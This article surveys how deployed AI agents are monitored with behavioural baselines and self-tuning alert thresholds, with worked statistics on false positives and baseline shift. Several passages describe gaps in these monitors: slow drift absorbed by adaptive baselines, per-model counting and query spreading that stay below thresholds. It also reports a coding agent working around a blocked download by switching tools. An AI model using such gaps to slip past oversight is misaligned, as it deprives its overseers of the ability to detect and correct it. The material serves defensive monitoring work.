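# Self-tuning detection rules and shifting behavioural baselines in the monitoring of deployed AI systems

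## What is a behavioural baseline, and what does it mean for a rule to tune itself?

A deployed AI system is one that people already use for real work. It may be a chatbot that answers customers, or an agent, meaning a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as databases, e-mail and payment systems. Organisations that run these systems usually monitor them by recording what they do and checking the records, called telemetry, for faults, misuse and attacks. A detection rule is a test on telemetry that raises an alert when its condition holds.

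Many detection rules compare measurements of a system with its behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what the system normally does. They raise an alert when a measurement is too far from the baseline, beyond a limit called the threshold. A static rule stays the same until a person changes it. A self-tuning rule automatically updates its baseline, threshold or list of exceptions using data that arrives after deployment.

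The idea is older than language models. NIDES, an intrusion-detection system that the research institute SRI built in the 1990s, "adaptively learns what is normal" for individual users, groups, remote hosts and the monitored system as a whole. It flags large deviations as possible intrusions. The same method now applies to AI agents, whose normal behaviour shifts whenever somebody changes the model, the prompt, the tools or the users.

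### From a record to an alert

An agent's telemetry is a stream of structured records, roughly one per operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a common format proposed by an open-source project, has separate record types for invoking an agent, calling a model and executing a tool. The fields hold the agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation it belongs to, the model requested, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models process). The text of messages and system instructions is optional, so a log may show that an agent sent 1,200 tokens to a model and then queried a database, but not what the message or query contained. The format still had "Development" status in April 2026, so field names may change.

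*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends recording much more: prompts, the versions and sources of retrieved documents, the name of each tool with a fingerprint of its arguments and results, policy decisions and costs. All of this should go into logs that nobody can edit undetected. *TraceAegis* (2025), a research system for spotting abnormal agent behaviour, reads only tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, collected at a network gateway. Its designers chose this because whoever monitors an agent often has no access to its prompts or internal reasoning.

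Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* is an example of how such records become an alert. It covers Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which companies use models from several developers. Every ten minutes, the rule searches the last hour of records for those in which Bedrock refused access, groups them by user, model and cloud account, and raises an alert for any group with more than three refusals. Because the rule counts refusals for each model separately, a user who tries four forbidden models three times each collects twelve refusals without triggering an alert.

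### Forbidden acts and unusual acts

Some rules need no baseline. Enforcing "This agent may never read payroll data" requires a list of payroll tables and a record of what the agent read. Every read raises an alert, however often the agent has done it before, so there is nothing to tune with data about past behaviour. Such a rule works only if somebody thinks of the act in advance and the act is always wrong. Many harmful acts are wrong only in some circumstances. An invoice-processing agent, for example, has to read suppliers' bank details, but it has no reason to read four thousand of them in one session.

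Elastic's rule on denied models falls somewhere between the two types. Bedrock's access controls block the models, and the rule counts how often a user is refused. It treats up to three refusals as ordinary error.

Suppose an invoice agent runs 10,000 harmless sessions a day, each covering one piece of work from start to finish. Tool calls per session are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. These figures are the agent's baseline. An engineer writes a static rule, "alert above 32 calls", which sets the threshold three standard deviations above the mean (20 + 3 × 4 = 32). About 0.135% of values in a normal distribution lie that far above the mean, so the rule would flag about 13 harmless sessions a day. The figure would differ somewhat in a real deployment, because real counts are whole numbers and often have longer tails. A threshold of 28 would flag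 about 228 harmless sessions a day. A threshold of 36 would flag about one every three days, but it would let more harmful sessions through.

The static rule came from a baseline. It is static because the number 32 stays the same when the agent's behaviour changes.

A fixed threshold also works poorly when one rule has to serve many customers. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) alerts when one account makes 500 or more successful calls to one model within a short window. The target is membership inference, an attack that sends a model hundreds or thousands of similar queries to find out whether particular data was in its training set. Each query looks harmless, so content filters are little use. But Elastic warns that ordinary agents, chat applications and load tests "will exceed any fixed threshold". The invoice agent, for example, would pass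 500 calls in under four minutes if it made 20 a session, all through one account. Elastic also warns that an attacker who spaces out the queries, or spreads them over several accounts, will stay below the threshold. It advises customers to adjust the number to their own deployment, and adds that definitive detection needs a baseline for each account.

*AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives similar advice for agents. It recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent before relying on a baseline. Besides speed and error rates, the data should include how many reasoning steps the agent takes, which tools it picks, how often it completes a task and how often it hands one to a person. AWS says that static thresholds miss gradual shifts and that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day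 as anomalous. It offers no measurements for either claim, and it sells the tool it recommends. The two claims are also in tension, because a baseline that adapts to legitimate change will also adapt to a slow change for the worse.

### Counting a rule's errors

Judging any of these rules requires three rates, each with a different denominator. Suppose an attacker hijacks 10 further sessions of the invoice agent in one day, perhaps by hiding instructions in invoices, and 7 of those sessions make more than 32 calls.

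| | Harmful sessions | Harmless sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| No alert | 3 | 9,987 | 9,990 |
| Total | 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless events that raise an alert, here 13 in 10,000, or 0.13%. The detection rate is the share of harmful events that raise an alert, 7 in 10, or 70%. Precision is the share of alerts that come from harmful events, 7 in 20, or 35%.

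Precision depends on how common harm is, so it can change even when the rule does not. If the attacker hijacks one session a day instead of ten and the other two rates stay the same, precision drops to about 5%. Analysts then open roughly 20 alerts for each real hijacking they find. This is why even a tiny false positive rate can wear out a security team, and why so much tuning aims to remove false alarms.

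A verdict is a reviewer's decision that an alert was a true or a false positive. Verdicts fill in only the top row of the table. Nobody reviews the 9,990 sessions that raised no alert, so the 3 harmful ones among them stay unknown. The detection rate also stays unknown unless testers stage harmful sessions.

### What changes when a rule tunes itself

Software could adjust the invoice rule's baseline, its threshold or the conditions under which it applies. People tend to call all three adjustments "tuning", but their effects differ.

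Software can recompute a baseline's mean and standard deviation from recent sessions. If the mean rises to 22 and the standard deviation stays at 4, a rule set to alert above the mean plus three standard deviations now alerts above 34, though nobody has edited it. AWS suggests rolling updates like these, with weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer windows for stable agents.

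The threshold can also move while the baseline stays the same. Suppose a program adjusts the rule to hold false alarms to about two a day. With the mean still at 20, it would raise the multiplier from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations, and the rule would again alert above 34. When a shift in the baseline moves the threshold to 34, the agent's behaviour has changed and the rule still flags about 13 harmless sessions a day. Here the agent behaves as before, but the rule has become less sensitive. A reader can't tell which of these happened from a log of rule changes that records only "32 to 34".

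Commercial products often move both at once. Microsoft's *Create a metric alert with dynamic thresholds* describes a feature that finds hourly or daily patterns in ten days of cloud measurements, such as processor load, and derives alert thresholds from them. The feature keeps using the history as it accumulates. Microsoft extended it to alerts on log searches in November 2025 (Ben Porat, 2025, *PUBLIC PREVIEW*). That brings it closer to agent monitoring, because Elastic's two rules are also counts over log searches.

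Tuning can also change a rule's conditions and exceptions. Microsoft's security-monitoring product Sentinel has a preview feature that identifies entities, such as accounts or machines, that keep appearing in incidents analysts closed as false positives, and proposes excluding them from the rule. An analyst has to accept each exclusion, so the rule does not strictly tune itself, though it would if software accepted them instead. An exception is a much blunter change than a higher threshold. Under a threshold of 34 tool calls, a session with 200 still raises an alert. If the rule excludes the account behind that session, the session raises no alert however many calls it makes.

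None of this retrains the AI system being monitored. When the invoice rule moves from 32 to 34, the agent keeps the same model, instructions and tools. The change affects only which of its actions reach a human reviewer. If a team retrains the agent but leaves the rule's text untouched, the rule may be comparing a new agent with an old baseline. The word "retraining" can cause confusion because some monitors contain their own machine-learning models, and engineers use the same word for updating those.

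### One agent, a class of agents, a user or an organisation

A baseline can describe any group of events that an engineer can separate in the telemetry. The choice of group determines which kinds of harm stand out.

A baseline for a single agent is usually the tightest, since most agents do a narrow job, but it needs enough of that agent's history, and a new agent has none. Pooling agents of the same class gives a new agent a baseline on its first day. Pillar Security's *Missing Agent-Specific Anomaly Detection*, an entry in a vendor's list of risks, recommends keeping both kinds. In its example, a coding agent that normally makes 5 tool calls a session makes 200 in a compromised session, and a monitor with only generic application baselines raises no alert.

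Pooling makes a rule less sensitive, sometimes much less. If the invoice agent is pooled with a second agent that runs just as many sessions, with a mean of 40 calls and the same standard deviation of 4, the pooled mean is 30. The pooled variance is the variance within each agent, 16, plus the variance between them, 10² = 100, which gives a standard deviation of about 10.8. An alert threshold three standard deviations above the mean is then about 62 calls, so the invoice agent could triple its usual number of calls without triggering an alert.

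A user baseline covers a person's or account's activity across every agent they use, so it can expose a stolen account that behaves oddly in several places. But people are less regular than software, and someone who uses an agent twice a month leaves little data to learn from.

An organisation-wide baseline picks up changes too small to notice in any one session. Suppose an organisation runs only the invoice agent. If sessions are independent, the daily total of tool calls has a mean of 200,000 and a standard deviation of 4 × √10,000 = 400. One extra call in every fifth session adds 2,000 calls, five standard deviations, and shows up at once in the total though no single session looks odd. A single hijacked session of 200 calls adds only 180 to the total, less than half a standard deviation, and vanishes. (Real days differ from one another far more than independent sessions would, so both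 signals would be weaker in practice.)

Salesforce keeps baselines for each user, each agent and each organisation on Agentforce, the platform on which its customers build their own agents. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a detailed summary of a March 2026 talk by two members of the company's security operations centre, describes the monitor, which covers 55,000 customer organisations and more than 12,000 active agents a day. Because prompts belong to the customers, the monitor reads only metadata: how often a session queries the database, what share of the data it pulls, how rarely agents touch the fields it queries, and whether those fields hold personal information. It scores each session by how many standard deviations it is from a rolling baseline, and ranks alerts by the combined result.

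The speakers acknowledged that a new agent produces noisy alerts for about its first 14 days. The early logs recorded what had happened but did not link the user to the agent, so the security team could not tell a heavy user from a compromised agent and had to get engineers to change the logging. They also built and then dropped a score for the complexity of database queries, because agents write the queries themselves and the score mostly reflected how each customer had designed its agent.

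The monitor produces fewer than 30 alerts from about 1.8 million prompts a day. The summary wrongly calls this a signal-to-noise ratio of roughly 60,000 to 1. An alert counts as signal only once somebody has confirmed it, and the team was still working on a way to score past alerts as right or wrong. The figure shows that the workload is manageable, but it measures neither detection rate nor precision, and a monitor that never raised an alert would have an even better ratio. The speakers also reported far fewer false positives with agent-level baselines than with user-level baselines alone. This is plausible because most agents have narrow jobs, but the summary gives no numbers.

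### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of these difficulties so far. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March 2026 as report AI 800-4. It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025, one with 33 participants from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts, and one with 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The report distinguishes gaps, which are areas that have had too little attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles to good monitoring.

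Rao and colleagues list "establishing performance baselines and thresholds" as a gap. They identify two barriers: the difficulty of detecting degradation and drift, and the lack of ground truth, meaning reliable labels that show which outputs or events were good or bad. They also report that logging is fragmented across distributed systems, that practitioners underuse the telemetry they have, and that an agent given the same task twice may do it differently each time. This variation is one reason a baseline for an agent has to describe a spread of behaviour rather than a single expected value.

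The finding on baselines is thinly supported. It rests on a few workshop remarks, including the question "Were performance baselines established?" and a call for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review, and the report cites no paper to support it. The finding also falls under what the report calls functionality monitoring, which checks whether a system still works as intended. The report treats attacks and misuse in a separate category, where the only specific barrier it names is detecting deceptive behaviour. NIST has therefore documented that practitioners find baselines hard to set, mainly for quality, but it did not test any method of setting them.

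The two barriers make each other worse. If the invoice agent's mean rises from 20 calls to 22, a monitor can easily detect the change with 10,000 sessions a day. But without ground truth, an analyst cannot tell from the number alone whether suppliers have started sending longer invoices or somebody has found a new use for the agent.

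## Why does the normal behaviour of a deployed AI system change?

An agent's telemetry can change a great deal without any attack. Installing a newer model, rewriting an instruction or connecting another tool can make new records look different from those the monitor learned its baseline from. A lasting change in normal behaviour, whatever its cause, is called a baseline shift. The term does not cover the ordinary variation of a system that rarely does a job the same way twice.

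### Scatter between runs

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured this scatter by giving six models the same 19 office tasks ten times each, 1,140 runs in all. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same call, so the differences came from the models. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the tool calls that had to be added, removed or replaced to turn one list into the other, and divided by the length of the longer list. A run that searches, reads and pays differs from one that searches, reads, checks and pays by one call in four, which gives a similarity of 0.75. The average similarity was 0.87. The arguments the models passed to the tools, such as dates and search terms, matched less well, at 0.69.

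The order of tools was more regular than their arguments, so its baseline can be tighter. Vague requests made both less regular, with tool order falling from 0.89 to 0.79 and arguments from 0.72 to 0.52. The models tested are now old (they included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4), so the exact figures may not hold for current agents.

Some variation in an AI system's behaviour comes from the infrastructure that runs it. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers process requests in batches and spread them over different chips, and that both practices slightly alter a model's calculations for an identical prompt.

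Any measure of change has to allow for this. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely, proposes a simple one for two consecutive versions, t and t+1:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

gₜ(x) is version t's outcome for request x, such as answering it or passing it to a person. D is the share of requests on which the two versions' outcomes differ. If a system sometimes gives different outcomes for the same request, D will be above zero even when nobody has changed anything. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version the same questions again, and its answers differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). If a system's outcomes differ 7% of the time when requests are repeated,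 a D of 5% between versions would be no evidence of change.

### Sudden, gradual and recurring change

Suppose the company with the invoice agent connects a new tool that looks up each supplier in a business register. The mean rises from 20 tool calls a session to 28, and the standard deviation stays at 4. This is a sudden change because behaviour moves to a new level at once and stays there. The static limit of 32 used to be three standard deviations above the mean and is now only one. About 16% of a normal distribution lies beyond that point, so the rule flags 1,587 of the 10,000 harmless sessions a day, up from 13. If an attacker hijacks ten more sessions and the rule flags all of them, its precision is only 0.6%.

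Normal behaviour can change gradually. If the mean rises by one call a week for eight weeks, the daily number of false alarms climbs from 13 to 30 after the first week, 228 after the fourth and 1,587 after the eighth. A sudden jump of eight calls would lead to the same number, but the cause of a gradual rise is harder to find. An engineer can match a jump to an entry in the release log, but a gradual rise may not match any single entry.

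Some changes in normal behaviour recur. If suppliers send most of their invoices at the end of the month, the agent is busier then, but a baseline built on the two to four weeks of data that AWS recommends includes at most one month-end. Other cycles are much longer. A healthcare security leader quoted in Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* described authorised users who access a system several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A monitor that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag these users' legitimate work.

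### A new model version

A new model is usually the easiest cause to identify, because the model's name in the log changes on the same day as the behaviour. One customer quoted in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* reported a third fewer turns and tool calls than with Opus 4.8 on difficult financial-modelling tasks. This is a testimonial on a sales page, but a drop of that size could let an attack go undetected, which a count of false alarms would not show. A one-third cut would take the invoice agent from 20 calls in a typical session to about 13. A hijacking that adds 15 calls would then bring the total to about 28 instead of 35, below the alert limit of 32.

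Other measurements can rise after a model upgrade. Anthropic warns in a migration guide that a workload that ran without extended reasoning on Opus 4.8 can produce more output tokens per request on Opus 5. Small upgrades can also change behaviour. In its guide for moving from Claude Fable 5 to 5.1, Anthropic calls the switch mostly "drop-in" but lists three differences in how the model behaves as an agent.

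Changes in output format show up as errors in the software that reads the output. In a small manual test of several Claude versions, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript where the task required Python, and that Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra metadata. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safe-encoding test the next. The paper suggests that the provider made an unannounced change, but random variation could also explain a single failure.

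Developers sometimes change the model behind a deployed system silently. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined what nine model developers publish about their versions. All nine offer dated or otherwise versioned names, but many customers use an alias, a general name that the developer can point at a newer model. A log that records only the alias will not show the switch. The alias "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Only two of the nine developers published a central list of which version each alias currently refers to.

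Ten releases in nineteen months is about one every two months, so a team that spends two to four weeks collecting a baseline would use a quarter to a half of each version's life doing so.

Chauvin and colleagues tried to measure how often models change without announcement. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, and tracked the probabilities of the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, which any company can download and host. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, and a small shift in probabilities may not alter an agent's tool calls. The figure is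 therefore best read as a rate of suspected technical changes, some of which would not shift an agent's baseline.

Two reports from 2026 describe larger changes in models whose names stayed the same, but the evidence about the cause is weaker. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* used a dated version of GPT-4o to evaluate other agents. A score for the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. But a fault in the experiment's software could also produce an exact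 zero in every run, and Chauvin and colleagues had detected no change in the same dated version from June to December 2025.

### An edited prompt or setting

A few words in a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, can change an agent's behaviour for every user. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a case from April 2026, when the company tried to make its coding agent less wordy by telling it to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in most final answers. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. After users complained, broader tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction four days after releasing it.

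In telemetry, an edit like this would appear as shorter outputs under the same model name. Lowering the reasoning setting has a similar effect, so an engineer who sees only the token count would have to guess at the cause. Anthropic had also lowered the agent's default effort from high to medium on March 4 to reduce delays, then reversed the decision on April 7.

Not every edit is legitimate. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which the version of the chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A record of who changed the prompt and who approved the change would distinguish rogue edits from bad updates far better than any measurement of the outputs.

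### A new tool or permission

When an agent gains a tool, the tool's name appears in the log for the first time, and the number of calls per session often rises. A new permission is less obvious in the log. An agent given access to more of a database, for example, calls the same tool as before, but requests that used to fail now succeed, and new table names appear in the arguments.

Some tools change several measurements at once. OpenAI's builder's guide to GPT-5.6 describes a feature that lets the model write a short program to call other tools in parallel and filter their results, so the model does not have to read every result. An agent that starts using this feature could make more tool calls while processing fewer tokens.

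New tools can also cause an agent to trigger rules that engineers wrote to catch human intruders. Sophos sells software that blocks suspicious actions on Windows machines. In July 2026 it published an analysis of the rules that AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex triggered over seven days in June. Sophos counted the machines on which each rule was triggered, so an agent that triggered one rule fifty times on one laptop would count once.

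Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* attributes 56.2% of hits on blocking rules to rules about access to stored credentials, 28.8% to rules about running suspicious commands, and 4.1% to rules against little-known programs. Among hits on Sophos' silent rules, which record an action without blocking it, evasion of defences accounted for 38.5% and communication patterns typical of attackers for 34.0%.

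The credential rule that triggered most often accounted for 42.6% of the triggers in its group. It blocks programs that decrypt the login data stored in a web browser. Some of these triggers came from GStack, a popular add-on for coding agents, whose browsing skill decrypts this data to automate a browser session. When a developer installs GStack, the agent gains a useful ability, but using it regularly produces behaviour that looks like password theft.

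Sophos gives percentages but no number of machines. The percentages for blocked actions match 41, 21 and 3 machines out of 73, and those for the four credential rules (42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%) match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. The sample may therefore have been very small, but this is a guess, since larger samples could round to the same figures. The analysis also has no earlier period for comparison and no count of harmless activity that raised no alert, so it can't be used to calculate a trend or a false positive rate. The Hacker News (2026) called it a narrow window on one vendor's customers, and Sophos describes the data as a first pass and the shift as "not large yet". The data is good evidence that ordinary agents trigger these rules, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do.

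### New users and new tasks

An agent's behaviour can change because people ask it to do different things, even when its model, system prompt and permissions stay the same. Typical signs would be unfamiliar account names, longer user prompts or a new mix of tools.

The spread of behaviour may change more than its average. Suppose a second department starts using the invoice agent and sends vaguer requests. In Yagubyan's tests, vaguer requests made agents behave less regularly. If the mean stays at 20 calls but the standard deviation grows from 4 to 6, the limit of 32 is two standard deviations above the mean instead of three, and the rule flags about 228 harmless sessions a day. A dashboard that plots only the daily average would not show this change.

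### Accumulated memory

Many agents keep conversation history, notes or a searchable store from one step or session to the next. As this material grows, input tokens per call tend to rise, and old content can influence new decisions.

The way the surrounding software handles memory can affect a system's behaviour as much as the amount of memory does. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history in tests on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it used roughly a sixth of the output tokens. Losing memory can make performance worse. In March 2026 Anthropic shipped an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug made it clear the reasoning on every later turn, so Claude Code repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Users also reached their usage limits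 faster, probably because the missing text prevented the system from reusing earlier computation.

There is much less evidence that agents slowly get worse as memory builds up. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes that irrelevant history crowds out relevant information and that small quirks grow because an agent's outputs become its later inputs. Rath compares each workflow with its first 20 interactions, using an index of 12 measures such as tool choice and answer consistency. The index fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 50.6% in drifting systems, compared with 87.3% in stable ones.

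All of these results come from a simulation of 847 workflows, in which Rath gave the agents behaviour meant to resemble GPT-4 and Claude models. The outcomes depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they are not evidence of how often or how soon real agents drift. The paper's list of limitations is misleading on this point because it describes data from financial services and observation windows of up to 18 months as if the study had observed real systems. The proposed mechanisms are plausible but still need to be tested on agents in use.

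### Two versions at once

Companies often release a new version to a small share of users first, so that a fault harms fewer people. During such a staged release, the telemetry mixes sessions from both versions. If half of the invoice agent's sessions have the new tool and average 28 calls while the other half average 20, the combined mean is 24 and the standard deviation is about 5.7. A limit set three standard deviations above the mean is then 41, compared with 32 for the old version alone and 40 for the new one. A baseline learned halfway through the release therefore gives a looser limit than a baseline learned from either version alone. OpenTelemetry's format has a field for the version, and recording it with each session would let the monitor separate the two groups.

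Two of the three Claude Code changes, the lower effort setting and the memory bug, overlapped from March 26 to April 7. The instruction to write less came later, after Anthropic had dealt with both. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, and Anthropic says the combined effect looked like broad, inconsistent degradation. Its staff could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. As one remedy, Anthropic will roll out changes more gradually, which should limit the damage from a bad change but also means that two versions will be in use at once more often.

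A system's normal behaviour can also change without a planned release when a company buys one model through two hosts. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not have. An agent that sends half its requests to each host may get more refusals from one than from the other.

### Has the behaviour changed, or the meaning of the behaviour?

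All of the causes so far change what the monitor records. Which behaviour counts as harmful can also change, but this is a separate problem because the records may look the same throughout.

Let x stand for the record of a session. In covariate shift, some values of x become more common, but the probability of harm given x stays the same. For example, if suppliers start sending longer invoices, more of the agent's sessions will have 30 calls, but a 30-call session is no more likely to be harmful than before. In concept drift, the probability of harm given the same x changes. Suppose the company forbids its agents from sending bank details to an outside checking service that they used through December. The log for January 2 may match the log for December 30 in every number, but sending the details is now a violation. No statistic computed from the telemetry alone can reveal this change, so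 somebody has to update the rule or the labels it learns from.

Coding agents seem to have caused both kinds of change on the machines that Sophos monitors. Codex once tried to download a Python installer from the official website with certutil, a Windows utility that attackers often misuse, and Sophos's software blocked it. After trying variations for ten minutes, Codex switched to a second such utility, which another rule blocked. Such persistence used to suggest a human intruder, but now it may equally come from an assistant doing what its user asked. Another rule, more than five years old, detects a text-formatting trick that attackers used to disguise commands. Agents now write commands in much the same style, and Sophos has adjusted the rule.

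Sophos treats credential access differently. It argues that decrypting browser logins has become more common but is still risky whoever does it, so a rule that detects it should keep firing even if most of its alerts now come from well-meaning agents. More telemetry would not settle whether this is right, because it is a judgement about acceptable risk.

### Agents that vanish before they have a baseline

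Some agents do not exist long enough for a monitoring system to learn their normal behaviour. A program may create an agent for one job and delete it when the job is done. One software company's security chief told Help Net Security about AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. Investigators may see such an agent's network traffic but be unable to tell which agent sent it, especially if the agent is several layers down a chain of processes that each created the next.

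A limit based on few sessions is also imprecise. If the monitor estimates the invoice agent's mean and standard deviation from only five sessions, the resulting limit has a typical error of about 4.6 calls, so it could easily come out at 27 or 37 instead of 32. After 100 sessions, the typical error is under one call. An agent that runs only once has no measurable spread. The monitor can use the baseline for that agent's class instead, if the log records the class, but pooling agents makes the monitor less sensitive.

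A large number of sessions does not fully solve the problem either. The invoice agent completes 100 sessions in about 15 minutes, which is too short a time to learn its month-end pattern.

### What security teams report

In November 2026 the security company Abnormal AI published a survey of how organisations handle these difficulties. According to IT Brew, the respondents were 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees. Abnormal AI reports that 46% said they were "not at all effective" at establishing what normal behaviour looks like for AI agents. Even so, 43% expected agents to receive their largest investment in behavioural monitoring over the next two years. The next most common answer was connections between software systems, at 14%.

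Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in these results, having launched a product in July that builds a behavioural baseline for each AI tool and agent (Help Net Security, *Abnormal AI extends behavioral security to identities, AI systems, and insider threats*, 2026). The respondents also rated their own organisations, and nobody checked whether their baselines worked.

About two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective at the same task, which is not apparent from the headline figure. Few gave a middle rating, which is unusual for a self-rating. This may be because many of those who gave low ratings have no agent baselines at all. In a separate question, only about half of the respondents said they kept baselines for agents, compared with 76.2% for user sign-ins. If so, the survey mostly measures how many organisations have started, and is weaker evidence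 of how hard the work is once they do. Respondents named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as the main obstacles to wider use of baselines, but that question covered people and ordinary software as well as agents.

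## How does a rule update its baseline and threshold?

A self-tuning rule uses a formula to turn recent telemetry into a new alert limit. The common formulas give nearly the same limit on steady data and differ most in the days after a baseline shift. Each assumes something about the data that an AI agent can easily violate.

### Rolling windows

The simplest method keeps the last w measurements and drops anything older. From these the software computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the rule raises an alert when a new measurement x satisfies

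x > μ + kσ

The multiplier k sets the sensitivity; the invoice rule used k = 3. An engineer who uses this method assumes that the window is a fair sample of what the agent will do next. To convert k into a false positive rate, the engineer must also assume that the upper tail of the data is roughly normal.

The spread can be misleading after a sudden change. Suppose the window covers all sessions from the last seven days, and the invoice agent's mean jumps from 20 calls to 28. For a few days the window mixes old and new sessions, as it would during a staged release, and the limit rises from 32 to about 42 on the fifth day before settling at 40 on the seventh.

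A rolling percentile makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The software sorts the measurements in the window and sets the threshold at the value that a chosen share of them exceed. Long tails don't distort the threshold, but the method needs a lot of data. The invoice rule's threshold is the 99.865th percentile, which 13 or 14 of a day's 10,000 sessions exceed. In a window of 1,000 sessions, only one or two exceed it, so the threshold depends almost entirely on them.

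### The exponentially weighted average

In a rolling window, a measurement counts fully until the day it drops out. An exponentially weighted average lets it fade instead:

b(t) = b(t−1) + λ(x(t) − b(t−1))

Here b(t) is the baseline after update t, x(t) is the newest measurement, and λ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each update moves the baseline a fraction λ of the way towards the newest measurement. That measurement gets weight λ, the one before it λ(1−λ), the one before that λ(1−λ)², and so on. Roberts introduced the method in 1959 for industrial quality control, according to lecture notes from Montana State University.

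According to a rule of thumb in SAS's software manual *EWMACHART Statement*, an average with rate λ behaves much like a rolling window of w values when λ = 2/(w+1). A rate of 0.1 therefore corresponds to a window of 19 values, and a rate of 0.3 to a window of five or six. The method assumes that normal behaviour changes slowly compared with the window, or that the organisation can tolerate the lag when it changes faster.

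The invoice agent's jump from 20 calls to 28 illustrates the size of that lag. Suppose the software updates the baseline once a day with that day's mean and keeps the margin at 12 calls. After n updates, the baseline is 28 − 8(1−λ)ⁿ and the limit is 12 calls higher. The limit is then 3 − 2(1−λ)ⁿ standard deviations above the new mean, and this distance determines how many of 10,000 harmless sessions trigger false alerts.

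| Daily updates since the jump | Limit, λ = 0.1 | False alerts a day | Limit, λ = 0.3 | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.0 | 1,587 | 32.0 | 1,587 |
| 1 | 32.8 | 1,151 | 34.4 | 548 |
| 3 | 34.2 | 615 | 37.3 | 103 |
| 7 | 36.2 | 205 | 39.3 | 23 |
| 14 | 38.2 | 55 | 39.9 | 14 |

With λ = 0.3, the number of false alerts falls close to the original 13 within a week or two. With λ = 0.1, it takes about 24 days to fall to the level that λ = 0.3 reaches in seven.

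### What faster learning gives up

A baseline that adapts quickly is also noisier. If measurements are independent, the variance of the average settles at λ/(2−λ) times the variance of a single measurement, as Lucas and Saccucci report in their analysis of these charts. If the software updated the invoice baseline after every session instead of once a day, the baseline would wander by about 0.9 calls with λ = 0.1 and 1.7 calls with λ = 0.3, even if nothing had changed. Daily means of 10,000 sessions are much steadier, so noise is the smaller problem for this agent.

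A temporary change can make a rule miss more attacks after it ends, especially if the baseline updates quickly. Suppose month-end invoices raise the mean from 20 to 28 calls per session for three days before it returns to 20. On the first quiet day, the limit is 34.2 with a slow baseline (λ = 0.1) and 37.3 with a fast one (λ = 0.3). If an attacker then hijacks sessions and adds 15 calls to each, they average 35 calls. The original limit of 32 would flag 77% of the hijacked sessions, compared with 58% for the slow baseline and 29% for the fast one.

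The formula updates the baseline in the same way whatever caused the change. An attack that added eight calls to every session would produce exactly the numbers in the table, and with λ = 0.3 the surge of alerts would be almost over in a week. A lasting change also looks the same as a temporary one on its first day. A good learning rate therefore depends on how often an agent's behaviour changes permanently, how often it changes for only a few days, and how quickly somebody investigates a surge.

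### Several measurements at once

A session can be unusual in its combination of measurements when no single measurement is. Mahalanobis distance captures this by taking account of how measurements normally vary together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

In this formula, x is the list of a session's measurements, μ is the list of their means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of each measurement's variance and each pair's covariance. With a single measurement, D is the number of standard deviations between it and the mean.

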